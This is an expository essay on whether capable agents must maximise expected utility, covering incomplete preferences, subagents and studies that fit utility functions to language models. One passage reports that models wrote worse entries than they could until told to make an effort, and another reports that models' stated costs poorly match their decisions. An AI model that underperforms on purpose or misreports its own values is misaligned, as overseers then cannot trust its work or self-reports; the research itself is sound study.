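A common argument that capable systems will have utility functions underlies this exchange. Its first premise is that, according to certain "coherence theorems", any system that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available one. Its second premise is that sufficiently capable systems won't do this. The conclusion is that they will maximise expected utility.

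In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone with inconsistent beliefs, put no constraints on preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

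Money pump arguments rest on further assumptions about how a system chooses. Thornley gives the example of someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference with the dollar added, they have what he calls a preferential gap.

Thornley points out that a gap doesn't force this person into a money pump. They might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, but they can refuse the second swap. They can follow the policy of never choosing an option that they rank strictly below one they have already turned down. This never requires them to act against a preference, and it protects them from every money pump that relies on gaps. Thornley assumes that their strict preferences are transitive, that they know what offers are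 coming, and that they can predict their own later choices.

Thornley replied to *Why Not Subagents?* that the missed opportunities come from the veto rule, not from the gaps. A chooser that looks ahead would see that swapping mushroom for anchovy leads to pepperoni, and could make both swaps without a contract. He proposed that the chooser should rule out any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one, then choose arbitrarily among the rest. Wentworth objected that real systems rarely know which offers will come. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain future as a lottery and apply the same rule.

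Filling the gaps in a short-sighted system's preferences would not always improve it either. Suppose two traps are equally common. In one, only a system that picks B over A gets a later chance at A+. In the other, only a system that picks A over B gets a later chance at B+. Whichever choice a designer builds in, the system falls into half the traps it meets.

To follow Thornley's policy, a chooser has to remember what it turned down, and a machine that responds only to the category of its present stimulus can't do that. The veto rule doesn't require this memory, because it compares the offer only with what the committee already has. The gaps in a simple system's preferences may therefore last because nothing in the system can detect the losses they cause.

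### Goods without an exchange rate

The person with the egg and the album is one chooser, so incomplete preferences don't require several choosers. Edmonds, in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals*, argues that a single agent may have utilities that can't be meaningfully mapped to a single scale. Somebody might want both income and love but have no way to convert amounts of one into the other.

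Edmonds argues that choosing between a job and a relationship doesn't prove that a person compared them, because some other process could have produced the choice. If we define the exchange rate by whatever the person chose, it is circular to explain the choice by the exchange rate. The copying function has the same problem, and Edmonds's remedy is similar. The explanation is useful only if an exchange rate inferred in one context predicts choices in another.

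Edmonds's main example is chess. Early in a game, players can't calculate which moves will win, so they judge positions by indicators such as the number of pieces, control of the centre and the time left on the clock. How they weigh these indicators depends on the position and the opponent. Edmonds concludes that the trade-off is a result of the decision process and not its motive. But a player who wanted only to win would also vary the weights, since a pawn matters more when few pieces are left. The example shows that no fixed sum of indicators describes the player, but not that the player has several incommensurable goals. Income and love are a better example, because they serve no obvious common goal.

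Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) note in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that preferences with gaps are very common in ordinary life, and that standard decision theory classes people who have them as irrational and provides no guidance for them. They argue for revising the theory to cover such people instead of requiring them to fill the gaps.

### Interests that take turns

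Subagents can also conflict when they are in charge at different times. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose books include *Breakdown of Will* (2001), argued that people and other animals discount future rewards hyperbolically. In a simple version, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of A/(1 + D).

Suppose a person can choose between 40 on Monday and 100 on Wednesday. On Sunday these are worth 40/2 = 20 and 100/4 = 25, so the person plans to wait. On Monday they are worth 40 and 100/3 ≈ 33, so the person takes the 40. No single ranking of the two rewards fits both days. If value instead fell by the same percentage each day, the ratio between the two values would stay the same, and so would the ranking.

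Ainslie describes Sunday's and Monday's preferences as successive interests that bargain with each other. Sunday's interest acts first, so it can remove the temptation in advance. In one of his experiments, some pigeons learned to peck a key that prevented a later offer of a small, immediate reward. Precommitment therefore doesn't require a person with an opinion about their own future choices.

People can also treat today's choice as a precedent. Suppose the same choice comes up every three days, and the person expects to repeat whatever they do now. On Monday, taking the small reward three times is worth 40 + 40/4 + 40/7 ≈ 56, while waiting three times is worth 100/3 + 100/6 + 100/9 ≈ 61. Monday's interest now favours waiting as well. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates only while they expect the other to do so. One lapse can destroy that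 expectation, and with it the person's self-control. On this account, the interests sometimes achieve a consistent ranking over time by bargaining, without a further self to impose it.

### Agents made of agents

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require an agent to have states that represent its surroundings, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. Their first example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright, so their standard is much lower than Rovane's. Groups have trouble meeting it because majority voting can make their judgments inconsistent. Suppose three people agree that a project should go ahead only if it is both safe and affordable.

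| Member | Is it safe? | Is it affordable? | Should it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. The group could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the answer to the third, but then it would go ahead even though two of the three members think it shouldn't. List and Pettit conclude that to be a consistent agent, a group sometimes has to depart from what most of its members think, so its unity comes from its procedure.

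Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every member gains by joining a larger agent. They represent each agent as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes and set its utility for an outcome o at log Pᵢ(o), so an agent prefers whatever it considers likely. This invites the objection to Friston's theory that people often want what they don't expect, although Lee and colleagues chose it because it matches how engineers train neural networks. The whole's distribution P comes from adding up the members' utilities with fixed weights βᵢ, which gives

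P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ.

A member gains if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution. With two possible outcomes, two members with different distributions can't both gain. Suppose they give outcome A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. With equal weights, the whole gives A a probability of 0.71. The second member gains but the first loses, even though both favour A.

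With three outcomes, both members can gain. Suppose one member gives probabilities of 0.3, 0.001 and 0.699 to A, B and C, and the other gives 0.001, 0.3 and 0.699. With equal weights, the whole gives about 0.024 to each of A and B and 0.953 to C. Each member has nearly ruled out the other's second choice, so their shared favourite becomes almost certain, and each member's expected utility rises from −0.62 to −0.53. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of members, no choice of weights lets all of them gain, and that members can never all gain if the whole simply averages their probabilities.

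When an agent benefits, the subagents inside it may not. For example, joining a productive team may benefit a person but not the part of them that wants to sleep. Whether the parts of a system benefit can therefore differ from one level to the next.

Ngo would like a theory of agency that applies equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. He suggests that subagents should agree on a procedure that gives each of them a reason to be honest, such as having one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. For larger systems, he proposes prediction markets for beliefs, auctions for control over actions, and votes for values. He accepts that such a procedure may have no beliefs or goals of its own in the usual sense, but hopes that its market prices and vote results could play those roles. One critic replied that if two AI systems merged and wanted to capture every shared gain,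 they would have to become a utility maximiser, perhaps after tossing a coin to decide which one. Ngo's objections to the cake agreement apply here too, since such a merger depends on each side reporting its utilities honestly and keeping its word.

Successfully dividing a system into subagents may reveal little about what is inside it. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution in their model can be split into any number of distinct subagents. A division is more informative if every subagent must gain from joining the whole, because some wholes can't meet that requirement. For example, no agent gains by joining a whole that treats all outcomes as equally likely. But Lee and colleagues add that the subagents need not correspond to any identifiable circuit in a real network.

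## What do utility functions fitted to language models show?

Language models are a convenient test case for attributing a utility function to a machine, because researchers can collect thousands of their choices. A language model is a network that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A sampling program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The network keeps no memory of earlier conversations, so researchers can present the same choice twenty times without earlier answers affecting later ones. It is harder to identify the chooser, since the same network can produce the answers of a helpful assistant or a villain, depending on the prompt.

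### From answers to utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues fitted utility functions to 23 language models. Newer models have since replaced most of these. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

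A model's answers to one question often vary, so the team used a random-utility model, in which an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, this is Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, or about 17 choices in 20. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, the team asked about roughly 9,000 of them, using a program to select the most informative. They then checked whether the fitted utilities predicted the model's choices on pairs left out of the fitting.

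For GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, the utilities predicted 92.0% of these choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Accuracy tended to be higher for models that scored better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with a quarter if the choices were random.

Saying that a language model acts as if it had these utilities is a fairly demanding claim, because the utilities depend only on the outcomes and, unlike the copying function, predict answers to new questions.

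The team also tested whether the fitted utilities follow expected utility. The gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average utility of its prizes was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.87 between capability and the size of the gap. The two utility scales could have differed, because the random-utility model measures the distance between two outcomes by how reliably the language model chooses between them, while von Neumann and Morgenstern measured it with lotteries.

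### Ten lives for one

The best-known result from *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would supposedly trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country X,

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X,

where N is the number of lives saved. Suppose a is the same for two countries and b is higher for the second by d. Then one life from the second country has the same utility as exp(d/a) lives from the first. If d is 0.23 and a is 1, the rate is about 1.26. If d is still 0.23 but a is 0.1, it is about 10. A dramatic exchange rate can therefore come from a slight tilt between countries combined with answers that hardly respond to the number of lives.

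The prompt is also ambiguous. It calls the options "observations about the state of the world", so a model could treat them as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, which would not imply a willingness to let anyone die. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that utilities depend on what a model already assumes about the world. A model that assumed cancer was cured might give little utility to the observation that cancer has been cured.

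In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the country comparison with different answer options, asking GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle every time, so all the countries tied. When they removed the middle option, an uneven ranking reappeared.

Forcing a choice can turn a tie into an apparent preference if something breaks the tie the same way each time. Someone who thinks two charities are equally good might always name the more famous one when pressed, without being willing to pay a penny extra to support it. The neutral answers aren't conclusive either, because "No preference" could be a stock phrase the model learned to produce when asked about the value of lives. The two formats support different utility functions, and asking more questions in either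 format won't settle which function would predict a decision with consequences.

Khan and colleagues also tested five models with questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between people in different countries. In another test, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Telling the model to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions.

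### Position and wording

Many language models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, require, among other conditions, that a model show no such effects before they treat its probabilities as stable preferences. Asking each question in both orders reduces the problem but also hides it. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome 10 times in 20, so the fitted function represents it as indifferent between all outcomes, even though it always chooses by position.

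If each pair appears in only one order, a model that always takes the first option can have cyclic preferences. Offered tea or coffee, coffee or juice, and juice or tea, it picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea.

The largest study of newer models is *AI Revealed Preferences*, by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026). They tested 20 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made each model carry out the task it chose. In one set of tasks, the models chose which questions to answer, most of them from Quora. More capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Removing six models with a strong position bias left a correlation of −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For a set of professional tasks, removing seven such models left a correlation of −0.25, which chance could easily produce.

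Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for testing whether a utility function over tasks fits. But if weaker models mostly choose by the options' position, the trend may show that preferences over tasks replace a position rule as models improve, rather than that incoherent preferences become coherent.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tried a different test in *Incoherent Values?*. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+, an improved version of A, to B. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, and counted how often the share of times a model chose each version never fell as the versions became more desirable. Across 16 model configurations,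 this happened in 59.5% of cases on average. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they agreed with its order about 97% of the time.

Larger models did not reliably score higher. With reasoning switched off, so that they answered without first writing out their thinking, the small, medium and full-sized versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%. With reasoning on, they scored 58%, 74% and 59%.

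A model can fail the test by changing one answer in 20. For example, a model that chooses A over B 90% of the time and A+ over B 85% of the time fails, although it still prefers both to B. Its preferences form a cycle only if it chooses A+ over B less than half the time, because it then prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+. Even a committee with vetoes would not have such a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a rising curve fitted most of the results closely, so many of the failures were probably small dips. Their results are good evidence against an exact ranking but weaker evidence against an approximate one.

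Changing the wording of a prompt without changing the options can also have large effects. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Paying with a gift card instead of a bank account also raised the share of premium choices by 36%. A special treat and a routine purchase are arguably different options, but it is harder to argue that the payment method changes the options.

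### Predicting more than the next answer

A utility function is more informative if it also predicts behaviour unlike the choices it was fitted to. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Answering these questions goes beyond choosing between "A" and "B", but the models are still only stating what they would do.

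Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the utilities affect how well a model performs a task. They fitted utilities to seven newer models, and these predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they asked each model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the entry won. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The table also gives the results of three other changes to the prompt.

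| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Added instruction to make an effort | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The fitted utilities predicted which letter a model would choose, but not how well it would write. The promised outcome made no detectable difference to the writing unless it was harmful. Models that did their best for any acceptable reward would show the same pattern, but these models had not been doing their best, since an instruction to make an effort improved their entries.

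*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap. It fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict the final round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

Another approach is to fit the utility function to the decisions themselves. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked separately for the probability p that the patient was ill and for a decision of "ill", "not ill" or "defer". Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. The expected loss is then 1 − p for "ill", 4p for "not ill" and 0.5 for "defer". The best decision is "not ill" when p is below 0.125, "ill" when it is above 0.5, and "defer"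 in between. A model with these losses sorts patients into three categories, and an observer who knows the two boundaries can work out the ratios between the losses.

The models' decisions fitted such costs substantially but not perfectly. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models to state their costs, the stated costs matched the fitted ones poorly, so a model's reports about its own utilities are weak evidence about the function that describes its decisions. The models also had trouble adopting costs that the prompt specified.

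### A signal that changes choices

None of this behaviour requires a value signal inside the network, but Mazeika and colleagues could predict the fitted utilities from a large model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. As with neurons that track value, such a signal might predict choices without helping to cause them.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations that predict a model's utilities also affect its choices. They fitted utilities to choices between tasks, then found a weighted sum of activations that predicted those utilities. In Gemma-3-27B, an openly available model from Google, the predicted and fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.87 for tasks not used in the fitting. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. When the researchers pushed the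 activations for one task along this direction and those for the other task the opposite way, the chance of choosing the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the push lowered it to about 1%, and pushing in a random direction had no effect.

This is good evidence for a value signal in the sense used here, at least for choices between tasks in one model. The main weakness is that although an artificial push to the signal can change the network's choices, the signal may influence them less when nobody intervenes. The push also worked best at an earlier stage of processing than the stage where the predictions generalised best.

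### Network, character or prompt

Gilg and colleagues also asked whether the signal belongs to the network or to the character it adopts. By default, Gemma answers as a helpful assistant. When it was prompted to play an evil character, its utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). No single ranking of tasks describes both characters, although the network's weights are the same.

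The characters seem to share some machinery. The direction found with the assistant predicted the evil character's utilities with a weak but positive correlation of 0.24. The signal was higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones under the assistant, and lower under the evil character. Pushing along the assistant's direction also changed the choices of all six other characters tested. The researchers found no clear sign of a further set of preferences that every character shares. One network can therefore contain a signal for "good" while the prompt determines what counts as good.

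Even a character may be too large a unit, because the fitted function also depends on how the sampling program picks tokens. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose a model gives x a probability of 0.9 when x comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. At temperature 1, the program samples in proportion to these probabilities, so x wins 60% of the time over both orders and the model seems to prefer x. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, so x wins only when it comes first, which is 50% of the time, and the model seems indifferent. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and Ajayi and colleagues used 0, which is one reason to compare their results carefully.

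One function would fit the whole network if the description of each option included the character, the wording and the temperature, but this would make it more like the copying function. A more useful test is how well a function fitted in one setting predicts choices in others. By that test, the evidence supports treating a model as if it had a utility function when it answers one kind of question, in one format, in its default character. The evidence does not support a single utility function for the network, and Zhou and Ackerman's results count against extending even the narrower function to everything the default character does.

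### What the developers wanted

The fitted functions do not reveal an external objective either. Wang and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They argue that developers are unlikely to have wanted this, since customers will pay for tedious work. But they could not compare the models with earlier versions trained only to predict text, so they could not tell which stage of training produced the preference.

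Mazeika and colleagues ran one experiment in which the objective is known, because they chose it. They used language models to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's preferences. Training raised the agreement between the model's forced choices and the assembly's preferences from 73.2% to 90.6%. But in open-ended questions, the model named its own highest-utility option less often, with the rate falling from 36.6% to 30.0%. An observer with only the fitted utilities could not have told which of them the researchers had trained in on purpose.
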